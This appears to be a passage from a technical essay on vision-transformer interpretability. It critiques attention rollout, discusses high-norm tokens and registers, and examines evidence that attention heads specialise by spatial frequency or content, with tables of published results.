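Abnar and Zuidema developed the method for text, and others later extended it to images, according to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023). Abnar and Zuidema's main test used a small transformer with six layers and eight heads, which they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key". They measured each word's importance in two ways: by replacing the word with a marker for an unknown word and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer, and by using the gradient for the word. They computed rank correlations between these measures and the class token's weights over 2,000 sentences.

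| Weights | Correlation with word replacement | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow through all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout was far better than last-layer attention on the first measure, but the first layer's attention did almost as well without any multiplication across layers. Attention flow, their other proposal, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from each word to the class token. They considered it more reliable, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and it is rarely used for images.

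In a second test, on 100 sentences with DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model, all the correlations with the gradients were close to zero, including 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for last-layer attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) also points out that the original evaluation had no benchmark that assigned importance independently of the network. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions, and they ran no tests concerning frequency.

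### The network that rollout describes

A real attention step has a matrix $W_h$ for each head, the combined value and output weights, and computes

$$X+\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h X W_h$$

Apart from the halving, rollout is exact for a network in which every $W_h$ is the identity divided by $H$ and nothing else happens. No head in ViT-Base could have such a matrix, because each head compresses a token's 768 channels to 64 numbers and so can't pass on a scaled copy of all 768.

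Because rollout leaves out $W_h$, it gives each head the same weight whatever information the head moves. In ViT-Base, a head whose output weights were all zero would have no effect on the model but would still supply a twelfth of its layer's average. A head that moves fine texture and a head that moves mean colour contribute identically to rollout if they attend to the same patches.

Rollout also discards signs. The entries of $R$ are nonnegative and each row sums to one, so rollout can represent only weighted averages. When a layer subtracts one patch from another, or a patch counts as evidence against the model's answer, the map still shows a positive share.

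Rollout also fixes in advance an equal split between attention and the residual connection. After 12 layers, the path through the residual connections alone, on which a patch never mixes with any other, has a weight of $\left(\tfrac12\right)^{12}$, or 0.0002. But Raghu and colleagues found that the residual connection carried most of the patch tokens' content in the second half of a ViT, and that even at the end these tokens mostly remained closest to their own input patch. Rollout may therefore mix the patches much more than the model does.

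Rollout leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation steps. In most of the models that Dovonon and colleagues measured, attention lowered the share of variation between tokens and the MLPs raised it. For those models, rollout therefore omits the sharpening that counters attention's smoothing.

Finally, the rollout map doesn't depend on the class being explained. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) uses a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. The explanation of the "tusker" score should differ from that of the "zebra" score, but rollout produces the same map for both.

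### Two copying heads that look like a blur

The ring of 14 tokens from the discussion of filters shows how these omissions can make high frequencies appear to be lost. Suppose a layer has two heads, and every token copies its left-hand neighbour in one and its right-hand neighbour in the other. Trained ViTs contain heads much like these, as the next section describes. Both are all-pass filters, like the earlier copying head.

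Rollout averages the two attention matrices. A wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ from token to token then has the response $\cos\omega$, since the two shifts go in opposite directions. Adding the identity gives

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\omega$$

which is a low-pass filter. In fact $\hat A$ is now the same matrix as that of the smoothing head from the earlier discussion, with half the weight on the token itself and a quarter on each neighbour, although this layer has no smoothing head. Twelve such layers multiply the response by itself twelve times.

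The same two heads can instead detect edges. Suppose the value and output weights read a brightness channel and write half of the right-hand neighbour's value, minus half of the left-hand neighbour's, into an empty channel. The new channel is then zero where brightness is constant and large where it changes. Its response at frequency $\omega$ has strength $|\sin\omega|$.

| Cycles around the ring | Rollout, one layer | Rollout, twelve layers | Subtraction by the model, one layer |
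|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At half the top grid frequency, rollout leaves almost nothing after 12 layers, while the model's edge detector responds most strongly there. (This frequency is 7 cycles on a ring of 28 tokens. On a ring of 14 it would be 3.5 cycles, and the wave wouldn't close up.) The residual connection also carries the original brightness channel through unchanged. The heat map for any one token would be a smooth bump, with 16 percent of the weight on the token's own patch and most of the rest within five patches on either side. Someone could easily mistake this for evidence of coarse processing.

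Rollout would give the same result if the model instead wrote the two neighbours into separate channels and left the comparison to a later layer, or if it added them, which would actually be smoothing. The model could do any of these with the same attention matrices.

Averaging also erases differences between heads, even where no subtraction is involved. If one head attends to the black squares of a checkerboard of patches and another to the white squares, each map alternates as fast as the grid allows, but their average is flat. A rollout map therefore can't provide evidence that heads specialise, in frequency or in anything else. Abnar and Zuidema mention that one can also roll out each head separately. That would keep the heads' maps separate but still leave out what information each head moves.

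### Why every row ends up the same

The theorem by Wang and colleagues about repeated attention also applies to rollout, so as a network gets deeper, the rows of $R$ tend to become equal and every token gets the same heat map. Su and Luo describe this as over-smoothing, in which all tokens appear about equally important. That can happen, but equal rows can still give some tokens more weight than others.

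Suppose that in every layer, every token gives the weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to the $n$ tokens, the same weights for all of them. Writing $a$ for the column of these weights and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, the attention matrix is $\mathbf 1a^{\top}$, and rollout through $L$ layers is

$$R=\frac{1}{2^{L}}\,I+\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{L}}\right)\mathbf 1a^{\top}$$

After 12 layers, the first term is negligible and every row is nearly equal to $a$. The heat map is flat if $a$ is uniform and has a spike if $a$ puts 90 percent of the weight on one patch. In both cases, $\mathbf 1a^{\top}$ gives every token the same value, so the result has no variation across the patch grid. The spiky map therefore has strong high heat-map frequencies even though the filter that produced it passes only the zero frequency.

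The image frequency of the content depends on the value weights, which attention rollout leaves out. A rollout map therefore doesn't show which frequencies the network processed, whether the map is smooth or spiky.

Published figures show only the class token's row of the rollout matrix, so readers can't tell whether the other tokens' rows look the same. To check, one can also compute the maps for a few arbitrary patches. If they look almost the same as the class token's map, that map mostly shows which patches all tokens attend to and has little to do with the class token in particular.

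### High-norm tokens and registers

In many trained ViTs, the patches that attract the most attention lie in empty parts of the picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced this attention to a small group of tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, these made up 2.37 percent of patch tokens. They became distinct from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, but supervised and CLIP-type models had them even at the base size. The original DINO had none.

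High-norm tokens tend to appear where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, such as in a plain background. Darcet and colleagues fitted linear probes to single tokens to find out what the high-norm ones contain.

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (percent correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | |
| Reconstruction of the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
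| ImageNet class (percent correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model (percent correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of texture (percent correct) | 63.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

The high-norm tokens have lost much of the detail of their own patch and hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses redundant patches to store this information. Someone reading frequencies off a heat map could therefore mistake a spike over bare sky for attention to something smooth, when the token there may describe texture elsewhere in the photograph.

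Their remedy is to train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no image patch and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the spikes. With registers, DINOv2's score for labelling every pixel of a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its success at finding objects without labels, in one standard collection of photographs, rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent. But OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, became slightly worse at finding objects when registers were added.

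*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high-norm tokens in a base-size OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten MLP units. The tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token starts attending to them immediately afterwards. When Jiang and colleagues copied the units' activity to a patch of their choice and set it to zero elsewhere, the spike in norm moved to that patch and attention moved with it. They could even arrange several spikes in the shape of a heart. The spike therefore originates in the MLPs, which rollout omits.

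They then moved the spikes out of the image into an added, untrained token. The heat maps became much cleaner, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. Switching the units off instead lowered accuracy by about 20 percent, so the model needs the stored information, but not in any particular place. A heat map can therefore change a lot while the model's performance stays the same.

*SinkPruner* (2026) gives more recent examples in which the class token's attention spikes coincide with high-norm tokens in locally repetitive regions without meaningful content. Repetitive regions can be finely textured as well as smooth. The 28-cycle stripes from the first section produce identical patches, so a high-norm token could appear in a striped area as easily as in sky. The resulting map would seem to show attention to texture.

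In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) propose that high-norm tokens are "texture sinks", tokens dedicated to carrying texture and structure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which split a token's vector into many candidate features, on layer 8 of the small DINOv2. For each feature, a vision-language model described the image patches at the positions where the feature was most active. The descriptions for high-norm tokens mostly mentioned background and texture.

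This evidence is weak for several reasons. The descriptions concern the pixels under a token, and Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens keep relatively little information about those pixels. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37 percent of tokens with the largest norms, in a size of DINOv2 where the earlier work saw no separate high-norm group. A fixed percentage always yields some tokens, whether or not they differ in kind from the rest. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses a similar rule, the top 2 percent in each model. When Varma and colleagues removed the five most active features from their selected tokens, the model's representation changed by only 0.31 percent, less than in their control condition. If the tokens were important for carrying texture, removing their main features should have changed the representation more.

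### Treating the map's spectrum as a filter

Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, make the inference from heat map to frequency explicit. They study vision-language models and take the attention from the words of a question to the image tokens, averaged over heads and words. They then compute the Fourier transform of this map, group the squared amplitudes into bands from coarse to fine, and scale them to sum to one. The result, $W(\omega)$, is supposed to be a filter that shows which visual scales the question makes the model use. Its effective bandwidth is

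$$G=\frac{1}{\sum_{\omega}W(\omega)^2}$$

which is 1 if all the weight lies in one band and equals the number of bands if they share it evenly.

The idea is sound for a single head, in a limited sense. If a head gives weight $a_p$ to patch $p$, and one value channel holds $v_p$ there, a word's token receives

$$\sum_{p=1}^{n}a_p v_p=\frac1n\sum_{k}\overline{\hat a_k}\,\hat v_k$$

where $\hat a_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the Fourier transforms of the map and the channel, and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. A flat map picks up only the channel's average, while an uneven map picks up faster variation across the grid as well. So the map's spectrum does limit which grid frequencies of the values a word can read. It places no such limit on image frequency, because the values themselves can encode fine detail.

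For example, a model asked "Is the wall rough or smooth?" about a wall that fills the picture might spread its attention evenly and get fine texture from the channels. All of $W$ would then lie in the lowest band, and Bucarelli and colleagues would interpret the map as attention to coarse structure.

Their averaging over heads causes the same loss as in rollout, as the checkerboard example shows. Some of the emphasis on low frequencies also comes from attention weights never being negative, which means that no Fourier coefficient of a map can be larger in magnitude than the one at zero frequency. This holds for any heat map made of attention weights, whatever the network does with them.

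Bucarelli and colleagues use $W$ to predict how much an image corruption will change the model's answers. They compare the frequency bands of $W$ with those of the pixel changes the corruption causes, and expect the largest effect where the two overlap. They divide both spectra into the same number of bands, seven for a grid of 12 by 16 tokens. But the token grid reaches only 8 cycles along its longer side, while the pixels reach many times that. If each spectrum runs up to its own limit, the highest band of $W$ and the highest band of the corruption cover different frequencies.

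The practical finding may hold regardless. Adding polite filler to a question reduced the variance of the effects of corruption by 70 to 81 percent in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Bucarelli and colleagues attribute to a broader filter. But the filler also greatly increased the larger Qwen model's confidence in the right answer on clean images, and they acknowledge that a score near its ceiling has less room to move. They answer that the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one also widened. This is good reason to believe the answers became more stable, but it doesn't show that a frequency filter caused the improvement.

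### What the variants repair

Many implementations can combine the heads by taking the maximum or minimum weight for each patch instead of the average. The maximum keeps a single focused head from being lost among eleven diffuse ones. For the two copying heads, however, it gives each neighbour a weight of 1, which becomes one half after rescaling, the same as with the average. The minimum keeps only what all heads attend to. The copying heads have no patch in common, so only the identity remains and the layer appears to do nothing. The same network can therefore look like a blur or like no filter at all, depending on which option is used.

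*GMAR* (2025) gives each head its own weight in the average. It computes the gradients of the predicted class's score for each head and measures their total size $G_h$, either as the sum of absolute values or as the root of the sum of squares. The head's weight is then

$$w_h=\frac{G_h}{\sum_{h'}G_{h'}}$$

This takes the class into account and reduces the influence of heads that don't matter for it. But the size of a gradient has no sign. If the edge detector's two heads have gradients of equal size, they get equal weights, and the same low-pass filter comes out. (As printed, the method also adds the identity to the running product and not to each attention matrix. It then keeps only paths that skip some number of early layers and use attention in every later one, so it no longer represents the residual connection properly.)

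Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with relevance scores that they propagate backwards through the network. These scores depend on the value and output weights and on the MLPs, so the method accounts for more of what rollout leaves out. However, it removes negative contributions. Suppose the class score rises with the edge channel and all brightness values are positive. The head that subtracts the left-hand neighbour then contributes negatively and is removed. Only the head that copies the right-hand neighbour remains, so the edge detector looks like a plain shift.

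Su and Luo's own method, BiCAM, keeps both positive and negative contributions. For each head, it multiplies the class token's attention to a patch by that patch's value vector and by the gradient of the class score. It then adds the results over heads and layers, without multiplying the layers together. This shows which patches count for and against a class, but it uses only the class token's row of the attention matrix, so it leaves out attention between patches, where an edge detector would operate.

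BiCAM also skips the first third of the layers, which Su and Luo regard as a source of low-level noise. When they used two-thirds of the layers instead of all of them, the overlap between the map and the labelled object rose from 0.28 to 0.37, but faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.475 to 0.463, so the maps looked better but didn't explain the model better. Skipping early layers in rollout also means that the product traces attention back to tokens that have already mixed, rather than to patches of the image. Such a map can't support the claim that a ViT relies on structure more than texture, because whoever made it left out the early layers on the assumption that they handle the low-level detail.

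| Variant | Omissions it addresses | Result for the two heads that detect edges |
|---|---|---|
| Average (plain rollout) | None | Low-pass filter |
| Maximum over heads | Dilution of a single focused head | Low-pass filter |
| Minimum over heads | None | No filter |
| GMAR | Class, importance of each head | Low-pass filter if the gradients are equal in size |
| Relevance and gradients, positive parts only | Class, value and output weights, MLPs | A shift by one patch |
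| BiCAM | Class, signs, value and output weights | Not represented |

### How faithful the maps are

A faithful heat map gives high weights to the patches whose removal changes the model's output. Su and Luo tested for this on a base-size ViT by blanking out the 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. Their score is the area under the performance curve when the least important patches go first minus the area when the most important go first, so higher is better.

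| Images | Rollout | Relevance propagation | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Rollout comes last each time, and the three other methods all use gradients or relevance for a particular class. The gap is much wider on VOC and COCO, where the test images contain objects of two classes. We would expect this if rollout's lack of class information were the main problem, since a single map can't explain two different predictions.

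Here too, a map that looks better isn't necessarily more faithful. On ImageNet, rollout's maps overlapped with the labelled object more than those from relevance propagation, scoring 0.36 against 0.20, but they were less faithful.

Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers still works better in some models than using the last layer alone. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared the two in small ViTs that detect manufacturing defects. They blanked out pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a smaller area means a better explanation. Their reference method, RISE, ignores the model's internals and measures how thousands of random masks affect the output.

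| Map | Silicon wafer maps | MVTec product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

Rollout performed better than last-layer attention and worse than RISE on both datasets. On the wafer maps, it also performed far better than a random order of pixels, which scored 0.480. All three methods did much worse on MVTec, where the figures come from a single training run.

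Rollout had no advantage over last-layer attention in a study of breast MRI scans. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches by blocking attention to them and measured the same kind of area, where lower is better. Rollout scored 0.413, last-layer attention 0.407 and a random order 0.512. Rollout with class gradients scored 0.336, but this rose to 0.409 when they averaged its maps over all classes, so most of its advantage came from knowing the class. GMAR did no better than plain rollout in this study, although its developers had found an improvement from 12.17 to 10.62 on their own deletion test with small photographs.

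How patches are removed can change the ranking. When Jia and colleagues blurred the selected pixels of the wafer maps instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score for the model they tested rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and the ViT fell from the best of four models to the second worst. They suggest that blurring leaves much of a defect visible.

That result also illustrates how little faithfulness has to do with frequency. Setting a patch to zero removes its mean brightness, gradients and fine detail together, so a large drop in confidence shows that something in the patch mattered but not which frequency band it was in. Blurring removes mainly the fine detail. The wafer model stayed confident much longer with blurring than with zeroing, so it may have relied mostly on coarse content. That evidence comes from how the input was changed, and the rollout map only determined which pixels to change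 first.

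## What has been found in individual attention heads

Rollout averages the heads of each layer, so anyone looking for specialised heads has to examine them one at a time. Researchers can look at where a head attends, what it adds to the tokens, or how the model changes when the head is disabled or altered. They have used such evidence to label heads for colours, objects, numbers and positions, and in one case for stripes of different frequencies.

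### A head that sorts stripes

Yeh and colleagues tested heads with images of known spatial frequency, which is more direct than judging a heat map laid over a photograph. Their tool, AttentionViz, plots a head's queries and keys from several images together. It reduces each query or key from 64 numbers to two or three coordinates, so every patch appears as two points, one for its query and one for its key. The plot is designed to place each query close to the keys it attends to most.

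Attention depends on the dot product of a query and a key, though, not on the distance between them. Yeh and colleagues bring the two closer together with two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. If they add the same vector $v$ to every key $k_j$, all the scores for a query $q$ change by the same amount, which softmax ignores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q\cdot(k_j+v)\big)=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q\cdot k_j+q\cdot v\big)=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q\cdot k_j\big)$$

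This lets them move the cloud of keys onto the cloud of queries. They can also multiply all queries by a constant and divide all keys by it, which leaves the dot products unchanged. For a ViT with 32-pixel patches, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.873 on COCO photographs, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always goes with a larger dot product.

Yeh and colleagues looked through this model's plots and found the head that sorts stripes by frequency and angle. The tool displays 10 images per head for this model. Each image has 49 patches and a class token, each with a query and a key, so a plot contains 1,000 points. Yeh and colleagues did not count how many of the 144 heads sorted the patches this way, or remove the head to see how that would affect the model.

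The heat maps support only the finding about angle. In images of concentric circles, patches attended to other patches with similar curvature. The evidence for frequency is the order of the points in the plot, but points can be ordered along an axis that has little influence on attention. The test images also make such an order more likely because they differ mainly in frequency and angle. One expert whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed was sceptical of these plots in general because some methods of reducing the number of dimensions distort distances.

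### Matching frequencies is not preferring high ones

Even if the plot reflects what the head does, this is a head that links patches of *similar* frequency, which doesn't make it a head for high frequencies. A small model shows the difference. Let $a_j$ be the frequency of the stripes in patch $j$, measured in octaves, and give the head these queries and keys:

$$q_i=(2\beta a_i,\,-\beta),\qquad k_j=(a_j,\,a_j^2)$$

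The score is then

$$q_i\cdot k_j=2\beta a_i a_j-\beta a_j^2=\beta a_i^2-\beta(a_i-a_j)^2$$

The term $\beta a_i^2$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and the attention weight is proportional to $\exp[-\beta(a_i-a_j)^2]$. With $\beta=3$, a patch one octave away gets about a twentieth of the weight of a patch at the same frequency. Striped patches therefore attend mainly to patches with the same frequency, whether that is 7 or 28 cycles, and the head is active across the whole range. It might help the model group patches that belong to the same surface, such as a zebra's coat.

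To select only high frequencies, a head would need either attention scores that rise with $a_j$ for every query, or value weights that pick up only fine detail, in which case it could attend anywhere. AttentionViz doesn't display value weights, and Yeh and colleagues leave them to future work.

The head must read the frequency of fine stripes from the channels, and whether it can do so depends on its layer, which Yeh and colleagues don't give. In the first layer, a query is a linear function of the patch's pixels, apart from constants and the rescaling by layer normalisation. A striped patch and its photographic negative therefore contribute opposite values to every score, as with the linear probes on patch embeddings. This means a first-layer head can match stripes only when their crests line up. Later heads can match frequency wherever the crests fall, because they come after an MLP.

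### Colour, neighbours and heads that attend to themselves

Yeh and colleagues also used synthetic images of colour and brightness gradients. One head's plot arranged grey patches by brightness, and another's arranged coloured patches by hue. Similar patches lay close together regardless of their position in the image, and the heat maps confirmed both patterns.

If the brightness head compares only the mean brightness of patches, low image frequencies mainly determine where it attends. The mean brightness of a 32-pixel patch depends mainly on waves below 7 cycles per image width, because finer waves largely cancel within the patch. Smooth gradients can't show whether the head compares only mean brightness. A better test would use patches with the same mean brightness but different fine patterns.

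Other heads attend by position. In layers 1 and 2, Yeh and colleagues found four heads in which each patch attends to its nearest neighbours on one side (left, right, above or below). These are real counterparts of the copying heads on the ring of 14 tokens, which pass every grid frequency at full strength. In a heat map, such a head shows up as one small bright spot beside the query patch, regardless of the content it moves.

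In several early heads, patches attended almost entirely to themselves. In one of them, the learned query and key matrices had a correlation of 0.94. Yeh and colleagues point out that no information flows between tokens in this head. One of their experts thought such findings could help decide which heads to prune.

However, a head in which each token attends to itself still multiplies that token by its value and output weights, so it could read fine stripes from a patch's channels and write their strength into another channel. Neither an attention heat map nor a plot of queries and keys would show this.

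### Objects, words and places

Most labels for heads describe what is in the picture or where it is. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, report that some heads favour objects and others favour backgrounds. They trained two 32-layer vision encoders that differed only in their attention. One used full attention throughout, while the other restricted 28 layers to small windows. For each head, they added up the attention that every patch received and used the outlines of objects in COCO photographs to sort the patches into object and background. If $P_h$ is the probability that a random object patch receives more attention than a random background patch, the head's score for an image is

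$$S_h=\max(P_h,\,1-P_h)$$

The average over images, layers and heads was 0.606 for full attention and 0.577 for windowed attention. Among 16 public models, those with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and those with windowed attention scored between 0.584 and 0.586.

A score of 0.5 means no separation, but a head with no preference would usually score higher, because the formula takes the larger of two values for each image. If the object and the background each contained ten independent blotches of attention, chance alone would give about 0.6. Smoother maps have fewer independent blotches, which raises the chance level, so the score partly depends on the spatial frequency of the heat map. The grid-like pattern in the windowed model's maps may have lowered its score for this reason. But He and colleagues also report that the same head kept its preference across all the images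 they analysed, which chance would not produce.

He and colleagues didn't measure image frequency, and fine detail could explain some of the preference. Photographers often leave backgrounds out of focus, so object patches may be sharper. They also scored the models on charts, using a brightness threshold to separate the "objects" (lines, bars, text and axes) from the light background. The full-attention model scored 0.627 on the charts, higher than on photographs. A head that attends more to sharp detail than to blank background would do well on this test without recognising any objects.

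A head's output is better evidence of what the head contributes than its attention map is. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) analysed head outputs in the language-model part of vision-language models, not in the vision encoder. Each word or word piece the model can produce has its own direction in the space of token vectors. For a topic such as colours, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each head's output the directions of the relevant words could reproduce. They ranked the heads by this share and multiplied the outputs of the top ones by −1 to suppress the topic, or by 5 to strengthen it.

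Reversing 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, removed almost all colour words from its captions, while the captions kept more than 80 percent of their quality score. For example, a dachshund's "pink sweater" became a "sweater". Strengthening 32 heads increased the number of colour words by more than 60 percent. In image classification, reversing 32 selected heads greatly reduced accuracy on six datasets, while reversing random heads from the same layers reduced it much less.

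This is strong evidence that the selected heads affect the topic, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. Reversing a head's contribution changes the layer's sum by twice as much as removing it, because reversing also adds the opposite signal, which could disrupt later layers.

On the texture dataset, one of the six, reversing 16 heads had little effect, and only reversing 32 did much damage. Basile and colleagues take this as a hint that more heads share this task. But the heads specialise in *naming* textures. A zebra's coat is "striped" at any distance from the camera, so a head that helps produce the word need not prefer fine or coarse stripes.

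*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) had earlier applied a similar idea to the vision encoder itself. CLIP represents images and sentences in the same space, so the method can describe the encoder's heads with sentences. Like Basile and colleagues' method, it uses the heads' output as evidence and takes its labels from language. A sentence can describe a surface as woven or spotted, but it doesn't give the number of cycles across the image. If a head carried everything above 20 cycles, whatever the object, ordinary phrases might not describe it well.

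Training can also create specialised heads on purpose. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) adds two losses to the training of DINOv2, both based on a random box in each training image. One loss keeps only the last-layer heads that attend most to the box and trains the model's output to match its output for the cropped box. The other keeps only the last-layer heads that attend most to the area outside the box and trains the output to match the model's output for the image with the box masked.

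Nozawa and colleagues averaged each head's attention maps over ImageNet's validation images. In ordinary DINOv2, most of these averages were concentrated near the centre, while in the new model they covered different parts of the image. They say that ordinary DINOv2 already has heads that specialise in different content. An average map would hide this, because photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle, so a head that attended to dogs wherever they appeared would still have an average concentrated near the centre.

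They also kept only the outputs of the heads that attended most to a chosen object and used them to search for similar images. On COCO, this raised precision from 52.7 to 55.9 percent in the new model and from 54.2 to 55.2 percent in ordinary DINOv2. The larger gain suggests that the new model's heads separate information by position more than DINOv2's do. But the added losses produced this separation, so it isn't evidence that ordinary ViTs divide an image by position or by frequency.

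| Label | Location of the heads | Main evidence | Was spatial frequency measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency and angle (Yeh and colleagues) | ViT with 32-pixel patches | Queries and keys, with attention maps for angle | Known from the test images |
| Hue, brightness (Yeh and colleagues) | Same model | Queries and keys, attention maps | No |
| Object, background (He and colleagues) | Vision encoders | Attention received by patches | No |
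| Colours, numbers and other topics (Basile and colleagues) | Language model | Head outputs, reversed or strengthened | No |
| Descriptions in sentences (Gandelsman and colleagues) | CLIP's vision encoder | Head outputs | No |
| Parts of the image (Nozawa and colleagues) | Last layer of a modified DINOv2 | Attention maps, selection of heads | No |

### Heads with several functions

A single label also may not describe everything a head does. Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, used attention maps to separate heads with one function from heads with several. The model was given spectrograms, images that plot the pitch of a sound against time. Each contained a chirp, a tone that changes in pitch, and the model estimated when it began and the frequencies at which it started and ended.

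"Frequency" here means sound frequency, which is plotted along one axis of the spectrogram. A higher-pitched chirp appears as the same kind of streak in a different place, and the streak's spatial frequency depends on its thickness, slope and sharpness. A head that follows high-pitched chirps could therefore be using only coarse image content.

The pictures also included titles, axis labels and colour bars. Bahador found heads in layers 4 and 6 to 11 that attended only to the chirp, and early heads that attended to text, the colour bar or particular edges and corners of the plot. One head in layer 12 spread its attention over several unrelated regions. Some of these descriptions may be too specific, because plotting software usually puts the title and colour bar in the same place, so a head that attends to a fixed position could look like a text detector.

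Bahador then disabled the heads one at a time by setting their query, key and value weights to zero. The model's error rose by an average of 0.11 percent for heads in the first three layers and 0.34 percent for heads in layer 6. Bahador suggests that the early heads are redundant or detect low-level features, such as edges and textures, that matter less for the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing a single head would do little harm in either case. The ablations also didn't test whether the early heads detect low-level features, which Bahador infers from the usual view of early layers.

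The clearest example of a head with several functions comes from a language model, where the tokens are pieces of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to a previous one, but it also links the pieces of long words and the two pieces of a year. For example, the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The three functions formed separate clusters in plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs.

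None of this is specific to text. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write different results in different directions, which later layers can read separately. In ViT-Base, each head passes on 64 numbers per token. A head that copies from the token on the left could therefore write fine texture in some directions and mean brightness in others. It would use the same attention map for both, so it would be specialised by position but not by frequency. Separating the two contributions requires analysing the head's output.

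### Why a label from a few images can fail on others

A head's label can fit ten randomly chosen photographs even if it fails for a quarter of all photographs. The chance of this is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6 percent. AttentionViz displays only four images per head for models with 16-pixel patches, and a label that fails half the time has about the same chance of fitting all four. These figures don't apply to synthetic stripes, which aren't a random sample of photographs. A head could sort stripes perfectly and still respond to something else in ordinary pictures.

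Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier work had identified one head by its role in answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to serve the broader function of helping the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text.

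A label can also be too broad. The head that links the pieces of a year seemed to do so for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that had not been visible in the examples. A head that matches stripes could have a similar limit, working at 7 and 14 cycles but not at 28.

In photographs, several properties tend to change together. If a head's attention map is bright on a zebra and dark on the sky, the head might be responding to fine detail, but also to contrast, animals or the centre of the frame. A photograph of a blurred zebra on sharp gravel would help separate these possibilities because the fine detail is in the background, whereas more photographs of sharp animals against smooth backgrounds would not.

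A head that attends mainly to fine detail can look different in a picture without any, because its attention weights must sum to one. Suppose the class token gives patches with fine texture a score of 6, itself a score of 7 and all other patches a score of 0. In a picture with 20 finely textured patches out of 196, those patches receive 86 percent of the attention. In a picture with none, the class token gives itself 85 percent, and the remaining 15 percent is spread evenly over the patches. A heat map that leaves out the class token would show only that even spread, and someone who saw only this map might conclude that the head collects global information.

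Rescaling the maps for display can hide such differences. Bahador's method sets each map's smallest weight to 0 and its largest to 1, so a map whose weights vary by one percent has as much contrast as a map with nearly all its weight on one patch.

Context also affects attention, because a token in a later layer contains information from more than its own patch. An expert interviewed by Yeh and colleagues suggested showing the model the same vertical stripes on a zebra and on an umbrella to see whether attention changes. Luger and colleagues found a comparable effect in text about a trip to Zambia. One head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia into that token. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The high-norm tokens that attract attention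 to plain backgrounds in ViTs may be a similar case.

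## How to test whether a head is specific to a frequency band

A testable claim names the head, the band and the kind of frequency, for example "head 5 of layer 3 in ViT-Base mainly moves image content between 20 and 40 cycles per image width". Saying that the head "handles fine detail" is too vague to test. If the specific claim is true, the head's output should be more selective for that band than the outputs of the other heads in layer 3, and removing the head should harm the model's use of that band more than its use of other bands. The experimenter should write down these predictions, and how large a difference would count, before looking at any results.

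### Stripes and filtered photographs

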